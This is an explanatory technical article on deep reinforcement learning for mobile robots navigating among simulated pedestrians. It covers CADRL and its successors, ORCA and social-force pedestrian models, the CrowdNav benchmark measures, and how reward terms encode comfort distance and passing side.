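# Deep reinforcement learning for robot navigation in crowds, trained on simulated pedestrians

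## What problem does the robot face, and what is a simulated pedestrian?

Crowd navigation, or social robot navigation, is the problem of steering a mobile robot to a destination among walking people without hitting them or getting in their way. Museum guide robots in Bonn in 1997 and Washington in 1998 treated visitors as obstacles that did not react, as Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues recount in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021). Since about 2016, many researchers have instead used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose better movements by trial and error. The trials run almost entirely in simulators, where pedestrians controlled by software take the place of real people.

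In the simplest case, a robot and a person move towards each other in a corridor. The robot's sensors show where the person is and how fast they are moving, but not whether they intend to continue to the far end or turn off at the next door. The person doesn't know where the robot is going either. Both may step to the same side, notice, and step back, which roboticists call the reciprocal dance. According to Mavrogiannis and colleagues, this happens because the robot mispredicts what the person will do, its movement surprises them, and they react in a way that is even harder to predict.

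### The task

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put this encounter into a form that much later work has kept. (Their learned policy goes by the name CADRL.) Every agent, whether robot or person, is a disc moving on a flat floor. Part of its state is observable to the others: position, velocity and radius, five numbers in all. The rest is hidden, namely the goal, the preferred speed and the heading. The robot therefore works from 14 numbers, its own nine and the other agent's five. The task is to find a policy, meaning a rule that turns those observations into the robot's next movement, that will

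minimise E[t_g]

subject to |p − p̃| ≥ r + r̃ at every moment, and p = p_g at time t_g.

Here t_g is the time the robot takes to reach its goal p_g, p and r are its position and radius, and tildes mark the other agent's values. The first condition keeps the two discs from overlapping. E is an expected value, because the trip time depends on the other agent's hidden goal and how it chooses its moves. The best policy is the one that is fastest on average over those unknowns.

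The split between observable and hidden information is less clear in practice. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their robot only the positions of people, because a real robot has trouble measuring velocities and body sizes accurately. The task as written also doesn't require polite behaviour, so a robot could pass one centimetre from someone's elbow and still satisfy every condition. Mavrogiannis and colleagues propose a broader definition that adds a weighted social cost, but they leave that cost abstract because researchers have not agreed on what it should include.

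The problem also requires an assumption about how the other agent moves, usually reciprocity, which means that the other agent will do its share of the avoiding. CADRL's training uses a strict version in which both agents follow the same policy. A forecast in which nobody makes room for the robot is a common cause of the freezing robot problem, which Trautman and Krause named in 2010. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) quotes a definition in which, once a crowd is complex enough, "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe" and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Sun and colleagues argue that milder forms, such as creeping forward or barging in, appear at crowd densities well below the one that brings a robot to a halt.

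### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, the robot observes the situation at each step, makes a move and receives a number called the reward. In CADRL, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, a smaller penalty for coming within 0.2 m of the other agent, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a whole run, called an episode.

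Nothing in that list rewards speed directly, but discounting favors faster trips because it shrinks a reward the later it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, a common setting for a robot whose preferred speed is 1 m/s, reaching the goal after 8 seconds is worth 0.9⁸, or 0.43, and after 12 seconds only 0.28. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018; a different Chen and a different Liu) tested a policy called SARL with the penalty for closeness switched off. It never collided, its average trip took 10.55 seconds, and its average discounted reward was 0.338. Since 0.9 to the power 10.55 is 0.33, the reward in that test measured little more than travel time.

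The value of a situation is the discounted reward the robot can expect from then on. A robot two metres from a closing gap may be in a low-value situation even though nothing bad has happened yet, which makes value useful for choosing moves. A value network is a neural network that estimates this value. CADRL uses one for one-step lookahead, scoring the situation each candidate move would lead to a moment later, so it needs a forecast of where people will be by then.

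Actor-critic methods avoid that forecast. Everett, Chen and How (2018), in *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single network that outputs a value (the critic) and a probability for each of 11 possible moves (the actor). After a few steps, the training procedure compares the reward received with the critic's estimate. It makes the move that led to the reward more probable if the reward exceeded the estimate and less probable if it fell short. Another training term keeps the probabilities from settling on one move too early.

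Either way, training is hard to start. Everett and colleagues note that an untrained robot wanders at random and almost never reaches its goal, so its experience contains almost nothing to learn from. The standard remedy is imitation learning, in which the network first trains on recorded runs of an existing method. CADRL started from 500 such trajectories and SARL from 3,000 episodes. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2019) write in *Relational Graph Learning for Crowd Navigation* that reinforcement learning cannot converge on this task without imitation learning because the rewards are so sparse.

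Training does not seem to require demonstrations. In 2020, Liu and colleagues trained a network without them, using an actor-critic method and a reward that also gives credit for each bit of progress towards the goal, so the network gets feedback at nearly every step. They argued that a network inherits the faults of whatever it imitates, and that later training has trouble removing them. CADRL provides some evidence against this concern. Its network learned from demonstrations how long trips take, rather than copying the moves, and sometimes found shorter routes than its demonstrator even before any reinforcement learning.

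### Why the people are simulated

SARL trained for 10,000 episodes of around ten seconds each, or about 28 hours of walking. Five volunteers could in principle walk that long, but they could not reasonably be asked to go through the collisions. Collisions are a risk because the training procedure chose half of the robot's moves at random at the start, falling to one in ten by the midpoint, so that the robot could learn what unusual moves lead to. Training also has to start again for each new design. In *A Comparative Study of Human Motion Models in Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2025) trained 27 policies for 10,000 episodes each, at about 23 hours of computing per policy.

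A simulated pedestrian is a disc with a position, a velocity, a radius and a goal. A rule called the pedestrian model recomputes its motion many times a second from the positions and velocities of the agents around it. The disc has no gaze or gestures, and in the simplest models it has no front or back. Most of this research uses one of two pedestrian models.

### ORCA

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA, is a geometric rule for choosing an agent's velocity. For each neighbour, it finds the set of relative velocities that would make the two agents, modelled as discs, collide within a fixed time. The agent rules out every velocity that falls in one of those sets, then chooses the remaining velocity closest to its preferred one, which points straight at its goal at full speed. The method is called "reciprocal" because each of two agents makes half of the change needed to avoid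 the collision.

In the corridor example, the robot and the person are on course to clip shoulders, and a sideways change of 0.4 m/s in their relative velocity would just prevent it. Under ORCA, each shifts its own velocity by 0.2 m/s, in opposite directions, which adds up to the 0.4 needed. If the person is looking at a phone and doesn't shift, the robot still shifts by only 0.2 m/s, and they remain on a collision course. At the next step the robot again makes half of the remaining change, but by then the two are closer together and the sideways change they need has grown.

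This weakness appears in tests where ORCA steers both the robot and the crowd. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022) report in *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* that ORCA fails immediately once people stop taking their half of the responsibility for avoiding collisions. In the 2018 tests by Chen and colleagues, an ORCA robot reached its goal in 99% of runs among simulated people who did their half, and in 43% among people who ignored the robot.

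### The social force model

Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, a paper from 1995, described a walker as a particle that a goal pulls forward and other people push away. They were careful to add that nobody exerts these forces on anyone's body. A force here measures a person's own motivation to speed up, slow down or turn. In the notation that Van Der Meer and colleagues use, with the terms for physical contact and sideways motion left out, the acceleration of one pedestrian is

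dv/dt = (v* − v)/τ + Σⱼ (A/m) · exp((rⱼ − dⱼ)/B) · nⱼ

The first term is the pull, which is the difference between the pedestrian's desired velocity v* and current velocity v, divided by a relaxation time τ. Helbing and Molnár set τ to half a second and drew desired speeds around an average of 1.34 m/s, so the pull on an average pedestrian who has stopped is about 2.7 m/s². The second term adds up the pushes from every other person j. In it, dⱼ is the distance between the pedestrian's centre and person j's, rⱼ is the sum of their radii, m is the pedestrian's mass, and nⱼ is the direction pointing away from person j. A sets the strength of the push, and B sets how quickly it weakens with distance, with each extra B metres reducing it to 37% of what it was.

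When two of these walkers meet exactly head-on in the corridor, each is pushed straight back along the line between them, so both slow down and neither is pushed sideways. Helbing and Molnár included a random term in their full model for such ties, where left and right are equally good. Van Der Meer and colleagues add a push at right angles, so that people whose paths cross slide around each other.

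Unlike ORCA, the model does not assume that walkers share responsibility for avoiding a collision. Each walker responds to how near the others are, whether or not they are responding too. Helbing and Molnár's simulated crowds formed lanes in a busy walkway and took turns at a narrow door, as real crowds do, though nobody had programmed either behaviour. This is decent evidence that the model captures how crowds of people move, but it is no evidence about how a person behaves towards a robot, which the model was not built to describe.

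### CrowdNav and its measures

Much of this research uses the CrowdNav simulator, which Chen and colleagues built for their 2018 work and whose code Van Der Meer and colleagues were still building on in 2025. ORCA controls the simulated people, with settings drawn at random so that they don't all behave alike. In the standard test, circle crossing, the simulator scatters people around a circle of 4 m radius and gives each a goal on the opposite side, so that everyone reaches the middle at about the same time. In the version Chen and colleagues used in 2019, there are five people, and the robot would take 8 seconds to reach its goal in a straight line at its top speed of 1 m/s. It can instantly move in any of 16 directions at any of 5 speeds. Each policy is scored on 500 random test cases.

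A simulator setting controls whether pedestrians react to the robot. When the robot is visible, the pedestrian model uses its position and velocity like those of any other agent, and people make way for it. When the robot is invisible, people avoid one another but walk as though it were not there. Chen and colleagues used the invisible setting as a clean test of whether a policy can anticipate people, since the robot cannot influence their paths. Liu and colleagues trained with it in 2020 and 2022 so that the robot would not learn to force everyone else to yield, though they acknowledged in the later paper that real people do react to robots. Van Der Meer and colleagues trained with an invisible robot and tested with a visible one. The invisible setting also makes some collisions unavoidable, for instance when people close in on the robot from all sides.

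The basic measure is the success rate, the share of test runs in which the robot reaches its goal in time and without a collision. The other runs end in a collision or a timeout, and the split between them matters as much as the total because, in a hospital for example, hitting someone has different consequences from arriving late. In the 2018 tests with an invisible robot, all of ORCA's failures were collisions. In the 2025 tests by Van Der Meer and colleagues, every failure was a timeout.

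Extra time to goal is the time the robot took minus the time it would have needed in a straight line at its preferred speed. In the five-person circle crossing, that is any time beyond 8 seconds. Time and distance figures need reading alongside the success rate, because researchers often average them over successful runs only. In the harder of the two simulated crowds in the 2022 study by Liu and colleagues, a robot steered by the social force model had the shortest average path of any method, 15.93 m, but it succeeded in only 29% of runs, mostly the easy ones.

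Studies agree least on how to measure comfort. Chen and colleagues count the share of time the robot's edge is less than 0.2 m from the nearest person's edge. Van Der Meer and colleagues count the share of time the robot stays more than 0.5 m away from people, in successful runs only. In their 2022 study, Liu and colleagues count an intrusion whenever the robot overlaps a spot that a person will occupy within the next five time steps. A robot can do well on the first measure and badly on the third by crossing someone's path without coming within 0.2 m of them.

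## How does a value network choose the robot's next move?

CADRL chooses the robot's velocity by looking a single one-second step ahead and taking the candidate that leads to the situation its value network rates highest. This one-second step became the method's weak point, and much of what CADRL's successors changed relates to it.

### The network and its training

The 14 numbers that describe an encounter include irrelevant information, since two people pass each other the same way whether the corridor runs north or east. Chen and colleagues therefore described every situation in coordinates centered on the robot, with the x-axis pointing at its goal. This replaces the four coordinates of the robot and its goal with one number, the distance left to travel. They also added quantities that the network would otherwise have to work out, such as the distance between the agents and the sum of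 their radii, which brings the input to 15 numbers. The network has three hidden layers of 150, 100 and 100 units and a single output, the value. Layers twice as wide gave similar paths but took twice as long to run.

The 500 demonstration trajectories came from ORCA. Each moment of a trajectory provides one training pair, made up of the situation and the value it turned out to have:

y = γ^(t_g · v_pref)

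Here t_g is the time the agent still needed to reach its goal, v_pref is its preferred speed and γ is the discount factor. Without v_pref in the exponent, slow agents would have values close to zero. The trajectories yielded about 20,000 pairs, and fitting the network to them took under ten minutes. The resulting paths kept agents farther apart than necessary. In one test, two agents stayed more than 0.4 m apart, although the reward penalises only gaps under 0.2 m.

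The rest of the training is self-play. In each episode, the simulator generates random encounters, and both agents choose their moves with the current network, except for a share they make at random. Every trajectory becomes a new set of training pairs. The targets for these pairs come from a frozen copy of the network, so that the network does not learn from its own latest output. The training procedure replaces this copy with the current version at intervals. The targets also include a small penalty for an agent that arrives quickly while making the other late.

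The new pairs go into a large store, where they replace the oldest, and each update uses a random batch from the store. This method, called experience replay, mixes moments from many trajectories in each batch. On the test cases that Chen and colleagues monitored, the values settled after about 800 of the 1,000 episodes, and the gap between the two agents shrank from 0.4 m to 0.2 m. The self-play stage took about two and a half hours on a desktop computer. They repeated the whole process with three sets of ORCA trajectories, and the times to goal differed by less than 5%, so the result doesn't seem to depend much on which ORCA demonstrations the network starts from. This comparison didn't test demonstrations from other methods.

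### One lookahead, worked through

With a trained network, the robot scores each candidate velocity a as

score(a) = R(s, a) + γ^(Δt · v_pref) · V(s′)

where R is the reward for the coming step, Δt is the length of that step (1 second), and V(s′) is the network's value for the predicted situation s′. To predict s′, the robot moves itself at velocity a and moves the other agent at its recent velocity, averaged over the last half second. There are 35 candidates. Chen and colleagues fixed 25 of them in advance, such as heading straight for the goal or keeping the current direction, and the robot draws the other 10 at random each time.

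Suppose the robot is at (0, 0) with its goal at (4, 0), in metres, and prefers to travel at 1 m/s. A person at (1.5, −1) is walking at 1 m/s in the +y direction and is about to cross the robot's path from its right. Both have a radius of 0.3 m, so they touch when their centres are 0.6 m apart. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the value be 0.9^t, where t is the number of seconds the robot would still need to reach its goal if the floor were empty.

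If the robot goes straight ahead at full speed, it will be at (1, 0) after one second and the person will be at (1.5, 0). Their centres will then be 0.5 m apart, so the discs overlap and the reward is −0.25. The robot would have three seconds left, so the value is 0.9³ = 0.729, and discounting it by one more second gives 0.656. The score is −0.25 + 0.656 = 0.406. The table compares this move with three other candidates.

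| Candidate | Smallest gap during the second | Reward | Discounted value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at 1 m/s | overlap of 0.1 m | −0.25 | 0.656 | 0.406 |
| Straight on at 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| 35° to the right at 1 m/s | 0.27 m | 0 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| Standing still | 0.90 m | 0 | 0.590 | 0.590 |

Slowing down is better than colliding with the person, and veering right to pass behind them is better still, because it delays the robot by about a quarter of a second instead of half a second. Chen and colleagues show a trained network making the same kind of choice. In a crossing where ORCA would have stayed close to its current heading, CADRL cut behind the other agent.

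The simplified value ignores later encounters with the person, which the network is meant to account for. After slowing down, the robot is at (0.5, 0) with the person directly ahead, and returning to full speed would narrow the gap to 0.11 m, inside the comfort distance. A network trained on many similar situations should give this one a value a little below 0.9 to the power 3.5. This lets CADRL account for events well beyond the one second it predicts explicitly.

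### What the constant-velocity guess misses

If the person notices the robot and slows to an average of 0.2 m/s over that second, going straight on would leave a gap of 0.34 m and score 0.656, the best of all the candidates. But the robot rejected that move because it wrongly predicted a collision. Instead it veers right, towards the spot where the person is waiting, which would reduce the gap to 0.12 m by the end of the second. The robot recalculates at every sensor update, so it can correct itself before then, but the averaged velocity that Chen and colleagues used to stop the robot from oscillating takes half a second to reflect the change fully. As in the reciprocal dance in the corridor, both parties have tried to make room and got in each other's way.

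The guess would have been right if the person had been looking at a phone. But the score combines two incompatible assumptions about the person. For the first second, they keep their velocity whatever the robot does. After that, inside the value, they cooperate and run the same policy as the robot. Everett, Chen and How (2021), in *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show this conflict in a two-agent crossing. The network's values alone favoured cutting round the other agent, the efficient choice. But the collision check assumed constant velocity and penalised moves towards that side, so the robot went straight. This avoided a collision but was inefficient for both agents.

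Some later work kept the lookahead and fixed parts of it. In the 2018 work on SARL, Chen and colleagues trained the value network on the next situation that actually occurred in the simulator, so the guess no longer distorted what the network learned. The 2019 relational graph policy of Chen and colleagues looks several steps ahead, and it had a higher success rate and less extra time than its one-step version. In one of their examples, the one-step robot backs away because moving forward would bring it uncomfortably close to someone. The two-step version moves forward because it also counts the large reward that follows. Value networks trained with replay and a frozen copy are still in use, for instance in *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025), which adds checkpoints along a planned route to the robot's input.

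### CADRL against ORCA

Chen and colleagues compared the extra time agents took to reach their goals with CADRL and with ORCA. They ran 100 random test cases for each number of agents, with every agent in a test using the same method. The mean extra time was 0.27 s for CADRL and 0.46 s for ORCA with two agents, 0.31 s and 0.69 s with four, 0.44 s and 0.65 s with six, and 0.54 s and 0.96 s with eight. Most of the gain came from the hard cases, since the two methods were about equal on the median test. With eight agents, the slowest tenth of cases took at least 1.01 s extra with CADRL and 1.84 s with ORCA. CADRL was slightly slower than ORCA when two agents met nearly head-on, because its reward made it keep 0.2 m away from the other agent.

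These results come from favourable conditions, because every CADRL agent was surrounded by copies of itself and the reciprocity that the network had learned to rely on was always there. The comparison reports times and separations but no collision rate.

Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno (2025), in *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation*, retrained CADRL separately for each number of agents. It did fairly well when a few agents had random goals, but in circle crossings with a radius of 2 m it collided more often than the other methods, even at low density. In a nine-agent example, the CADRL agents gathered in the middle and failed to avoid each other, while the ORCA agents yielded to one another and stopped. For these reasons, Nakao and colleagues left both methods out of their experiments with real tabletop robots.

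The simplest alternative Nakao and colleagues tested was a model-predictive planner. Ten times a second, it chose among 80 candidate velocities using a hand-written cost for distance to the goal and closeness to others. Like CADRL, it assumed that everyone else would keep their velocity for one second, yet it collided much less. So the constant-velocity assumption alone can't explain CADRL's collisions, and the learned value probably contributes too. The comparison is not perfectly even, because Nakao and colleagues tuned the planner's weights for each number of agents, while CADRL's training included no circle crossings.

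### Three or more agents

CADRL's network takes in only one neighbour. For larger groups, Chen and colleagues scored each candidate velocity against every neighbour separately and kept the lowest score, so that the robot chooses

the a that maximises minᵢ [ R(sᵢ, a) + γ^(Δt · v_pref) · V(s′ᵢ) ]

where sᵢ is the situation with neighbour i alone. In effect, the robot judges each move by the neighbour it suits least. The calculation grows in proportion to the number of neighbours, from 5.7 milliseconds for one to 62 milliseconds in a group of ten agents.

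Each score is flawed because it is calculated as if the rest of the floor were empty. Suppose that in the worked example a second person follows the first at the same speed, 1.2 m behind. Veering 35° to the right still scores well against each person separately. After one second, it leaves at least 0.27 m to the first person and 0.33 m to the second. But the robot is now heading for the space between them, which is 0.6 m wide, exactly the robot's own width. The score against the first person is based on the robot passing behind them, and the score against the second is based on the robot letting them go by. Neither score reflects that passing behind the first person would take the robot into the second.

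In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) compared navigation methods in 200 random cases with four agents. CADRL was the fastest, with a mean extra time of 0.41 s, but it sometimes came within 0.1 m of another agent. They attributed these close passes to the worst-neighbour rule, which lets the nearest neighbour dominate the choice, so the robot can avoid that neighbour by driving towards a third agent.

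Their own policy, SA-CADRL, replaces the rule with a network that takes in three neighbours at once. The value shouldn't depend on which neighbour is in which input slot, so Chen and colleagues used weight-sharing, which applies identical weights to each neighbour's numbers. After two such layers, max-pooling keeps only the largest number for each feature across the agents, regardless of which slot it came from. Two ordinary layers then produce the value. If fewer than three neighbours are present, the spare slots hold copies of the nearest one, flagged as not real.

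SA-CADRL also changed the training data. More than 90% of random encounters were easy, with the agent travelling more or less straight to its goal, so the training procedure stored collisions separately and drew from both stores. In the four-agent tests, the tenth-percentile minimum separation rose to 0.16 m from CADRL's 0.10 m, while mean extra time was only slightly worse, at 0.44 s. An added reward could also teach SA-CADRL to pass on a chosen side. Training took about nine hours, compared with two for a two-agent network, and SA-CADRL still used the lookahead with its constant-velocity assumption.

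### Dropping the lookahead

Everett and colleagues removed the lookahead in 2018 and explained their reasons in more detail in a 2021 paper. The first was the difficulty of choosing a step length. A neural network's output contains some numerical noise, so the step must be long enough that the candidate moves lead to situations whose values differ by more than the noise. In the paper's example, which ignores collisions, the values of going straight at full speed and at half speed differ by 0.034 with a one-second step, but by only 0.0034 with a step of a tenth of a second. A longer step solves this problem, but it also requires assuming that everyone keeps their velocity for longer, and that assumption fails more often as the crowd grows and people react to one another.

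Everett and colleagues found that training did not converge if the step was too short or too long. A one-second step worked, though they admit there isn't much theoretical basis for it. Learning also became unstable with more than four agents.

Their replacement, the actor-critic network with 11 possible moves, is called GA3C-CADRL. Its two training terms are

f_v = (R_t − V(s_t))²

f_π = log π(u_t | s_t) · (R_t − V(s_t)) + β · H(π(s_t))

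where R_t is the discounted reward over the next few steps plus the discounted value of the situation they lead to, and π(u_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the move u_t. Training reduces f_v, which brings the critic's estimate V closer to what happened, and increases f_π, whose first part makes moves that beat the estimate more probable. H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities, and β is a small constant, here 0.0001, that rewards keeping some spread.

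Each move combines a speed (full, half or zero) with a change of heading of up to 30°. After training, the robot takes the most probable move and no longer uses the critic. A decision takes about half a millisecond, around 20 times faster than with the lookahead.

CADRL's calculation specified what a collision was, but the new network lacks that structure and has to learn about collisions from rewards. Everett and colleagues first trained it to imitate a CADRL policy, after which it could reach its goal alone but was still poor at avoiding others. It then needed about two million training episodes, compared with a thousand for CADRL. Training began with two to four agents and moved up to ten once the policy had converged. Some of the other agents ran the same policy, some stood still and some didn't cooperate.

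The method still commits to one move at a time. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) criticises many current policies for doing this, and for often drawing the move from a bell curve with one peak, which fits badly when passing left and passing right are both good but the middle is not. The paper proposes planning a short sequence of moves at once instead. The second criticism doesn't apply to GA3C-CADRL, which gives each move a separate probability and so can favour left and right at the same time.

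### Reading the neighbours one by one

SA-CADRL could take in only three neighbours. GA3C-CADRL removes this limit with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of network already commonly used for sequences such as the words of a sentence. An LSTM reads one item at a time and updates a fixed-size summary after each. Everett and colleagues fed it the neighbours present at a single moment, so the sequence is made up of people rather than points in time. They described each neighbour with seven numbers, including relative position, velocity and radius. The final summary has 64 numbers regardless of how many neighbours there are, and the rest of the network combines it with the robot's own state.

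The table gives the results from the 2018 paper by Everett and colleagues, on 500 random cases for each number of agents. The figures in brackets are the percentage of cases that ended in a collision and the percentage that ended with an agent stuck. Extra time covers only the cases that every method completed.

| Agents | SA-CADRL failures, % | GA3C-CADRL failures, % | SA-CADRL extra time, s | GA3C-CADRL extra time, s |
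|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 (0.0 / 0.0) | 0.0 (0.0 / 0.0) | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.2 (0.0 / 0.2) | 0.0 (0.0 / 0.0) | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 2.0 (0.0 / 2.0) | 1.0 (0.8 / 0.2) | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 2.8 (0.0 / 2.8) | 1.2 (1.0 / 0.2) | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 9.4 (1.6 / 7.8) | 1.8 (0.8 / 1.0) | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 15.2 (1.6 / 13.6) | 4.2 (3.2 / 1.0) | 1.53 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 20.8 (6.6 / 14.2) | 4.0 (2.4 / 1.6) | 1.33 | 1.24 |

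The two methods perform similarly with up to five agents, but SA-CADRL falls behind quickly from six onwards. Ten agents are no harder than eight for GA3C-CADRL because the ten-agent room was 6 m square and the others 4 m. When SA-CADRL failed, it mostly got stuck, which GA3C-CADRL rarely did. With eight agents, however, GA3C-CADRL collided twice as often, in 3.2% of cases against 1.6%. That arguably makes it worse for a robot among people at that density, even though its total failure rate was almost three quarters lower.

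The LSTM contributed less than its place in the design suggests. In 2021, Everett and colleagues tested the changes one at a time. A policy trained without the lookahead, but with SA-CADRL's weight-sharing network, did much better than SA-CADRL in groups of six or more and a little worse in smaller ones. Adding the LSTM helped slightly, and a second round of training with up to ten agents brought another large improvement. After that round, a network limited to the three nearest neighbours did about as well in large groups as the LSTM, which took every agent as input. The LSTM's main advantage was that the number of neighbours didn't have to be fixed beforehand. The LSTM policy also worked in crowds larger than those it was trained on. In ten trials with 40 agents each, 395 of the 400 agents reached their goals, four collided and one got stuck.

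An LSTM can lose track of early items in a long sequence, so the order of the neighbours might matter. Everett and colleagues did five training runs with each of three orders: nearest neighbour last, nearest first, and sorted by time to collision. All three did about equally well for the first million episodes. When the group size went up to ten, the reward dropped sharply for nearest-first, dipped slightly for time to collision and barely changed for nearest-last. All three ended at similar levels, with nearest-last slightly ahead, so the order affected the course of training more than the final policy.

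Both policies are still used as tools and baselines. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses CADRL as the expert that generates training runs for newer policies, as ORCA once did for CADRL. In *GIANT* (2026), a policy that combines a planned route with a graph network had higher success rates and fewer collisions than GA3C-CADRL when the sensors were noisy.

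*DOBB* (Alarcon Granadeno and Cleland-Huang, 2026) reports a more serious weakness in GA3C-CADRL, retrained with its original LSTM, far-to-near order and 11 moves. When agents carried out each command instantly, as in the original simulator, 1.8% of ten-agent runs failed. With limits on how fast the agents could accelerate and turn, and no other change, the same policy failed in more than 80% of runs. In the full simulation, which also has sensor noise, agents could turn at 52° to 86° per second, while the policy can command an instant 30° turn.

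Training under the same limits reduced failures to about 10%. Replacing the fixed 0.2 m comfort distance with a zone that grows with an agent's stopping distance and position error reduced them to between 2% and 5%. Everett and colleagues' policy no longer relied on a guess about how other people would move over the next second, but it still relied on a guess about how the robot would move.

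## How do rewards encode passing side, comfort distance and progress?

GA3C-CADRL learned about collisions from a variant of the reward that Chen and colleagues gave CADRL in 2016, which is still in wide use. With d for the gap in metres between the robot's edge and the nearest person's edge, the standard form is

R = 1 if the robot reaches its goal

R = −0.25 if it collides (d < 0)

R = −0.1 + d/2 if 0 ≤ d < 0.2

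R = 0 otherwise

*A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) has the same goal reward, collision penalty and comfort distance of 0.2 m.

The third line differs between papers. The 2016 paper prints it as −0.1 − d/2, which makes the penalty 0.1 at contact and almost 0.2 at the outer edge of the zone. This is almost certainly a misprint, because a robot inside the zone could then reduce its penalty by moving closer to the person. Maddumage, Kodagoda and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Velocity-Based Reward Model for Socially-Aware Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take the reward from the 2016 paper and print it with a plus sign. Hosseini Semnani, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-agent Motion Planning for Dense and Dynamic Environments via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, print the GA3C-CADRL version as −0.1 + 0.05d, which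 hardly changes within the zone. Van Der Meer and colleagues multiply the whole term by the time step, 0.25 s. The table shows the reward for a single step under each version.

| Comfort term | At contact | Gap of 0.1 m | Gap just under 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 + d/2 | −0.100 | −0.050 | 0 |
| −0.1 − d/2 (2016, as printed) | −0.100 | −0.150 | −0.200 |
| −0.1 + 0.05d | −0.100 | −0.095 | −0.090 |
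| (−0.1 + d/2) × 0.25 | −0.025 | −0.013 | 0 |

Without scaling by the time step, a robot that decides four times a second is penalised four times as much for the same second of closeness as one that decides once a second. But scaling also means that two papers can both report a 0.2 m comfort distance while one penalises closeness four times as heavily as the other. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) uses the scaled term, and penalises hitting a person by 0.5 and hitting an object by 0.05.

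### The price of a second

The discounting that favours faster trips also sets a price on each second. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 per second and the robot is 4 seconds from its goal. Going straight there is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656. A detour that adds one second reduces this to 0.9⁵ = 0.590, so the extra second costs 0.066. Now suppose the direct route carries a probability p of an immediate collision, which ends the run. The direct route is then worth

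(1 − p) · 0.656 − p · 0.25

This is more than 0.590 when p is below about 7%, so a robot that maximises the standard reward should accept a collision risk up to that level to save one second. The 7% is an illustrative calculation from the reward values, not an experimental result.

The collision penalty affects this limit less than one might expect. With no penalty, the limit would be 10%, because a robot that collides already loses its goal reward. A penalty of 1 would lower it to 4%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take a penalty about 65 times the goal reward, which is one argument for using constraints instead of penalties.

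Trained robots can collide far less often than that, as SARL did in 2018, because there is usually a safe route that adds much less than a second to the trip. The limit matters when every safe route is slow, which is more common in dense crowds.

The same arithmetic gives the longest detour worth taking to keep a comfortable distance. At four steps a second, spending one second 0.1 m from someone brings a total penalty of 0.2 with the unscaled term, so a robot 4 seconds from its goal should accept a detour of up to about 3.5 seconds to avoid it. With the scaled term, the penalty is 0.05, and the robot should accept a detour of only about 0.75 seconds.

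### Choosing a passing side

The standard reward does not favor passing on the left or the right. When two identical agents meet head-on, passing on either side takes the same time. In their 2017 work on SA-CADRL, Chen and colleagues conjectured that social norms emerge anyway among agents that save time and assume reciprocity.

CADRL agents developed passing conventions, though not always human ones. Two agents swapping places passed each other on the right, even when they started slightly off-centre. With a larger offset they changed sides, because the other path was shorter. Two agents of different sizes and speeds passed on the left. The convention also depended on the network's starting values and its random training cases, so a designer could not choose it in advance.

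To control the passing side, Chen and colleagues added a second reward, R_norm, a fixed penalty whenever the other agent is in one of three zones. They argued that it is hard to specify exactly how people walk around each other but easy to specify what they should not do. The table gives the zones for right-handed rules, under which agents pass on the right and overtake on the left. Distances ahead and to the side are measured relative to the straight line from the robot to its goal.

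| Zone | Where the other agent is | How it is moving |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | 1 to 4 m ahead, up to 2 m to the right | Towards the robot, with headings more than 135° apart |
| Overtaking | Up to 3 m ahead, up to 1 m to the left | In roughly the same direction (within 45°), but more slowly |
| Crossing | Within 2 m | From the robot's left to its right, with headings 45° to 135° apart |

The crossing zone also has a condition on the agents' relative velocity. The passing and crossing zones apply only while the goal is more than 3 m away.

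Suppose the robot's goal is 6 m away and a person is walking towards the robot, 2.5 m ahead and 0.5 m to the right of its line. The person is in the passing zone, so the robot receives the penalty. It would receive no penalty if the person were 0.5 m to the left of the line. The robot can get the person out of the zone by moving right until the person is on the left of its line, and they then pass, each keeping to the right. Mirroring the zones left to right gives the left-handed rules.

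The zones don't have to be precise. Both ways of passing are equally quick, so a small bias is enough to decide between them. A robot that has learned the rule also seldom enters the zones. Training with the zones in the table converged after 700 episodes. Training with zones 30% smaller took 1,250 episodes and produced much the same policy. Larger zones could make training unstable.

Policies had more trouble learning to pass on the other side than learning to prefer it, because a trajectory can be a few hundred steps long and occasional random moves seldom turn a pass on the left into a pass on the right. Chen and colleagues therefore reflected some training trajectories about the line to the goal, which turns a left-handed encounter into a right-handed one. Without the mirrored trajectories, policies could still pass on the wrong side after 2,000 episodes.

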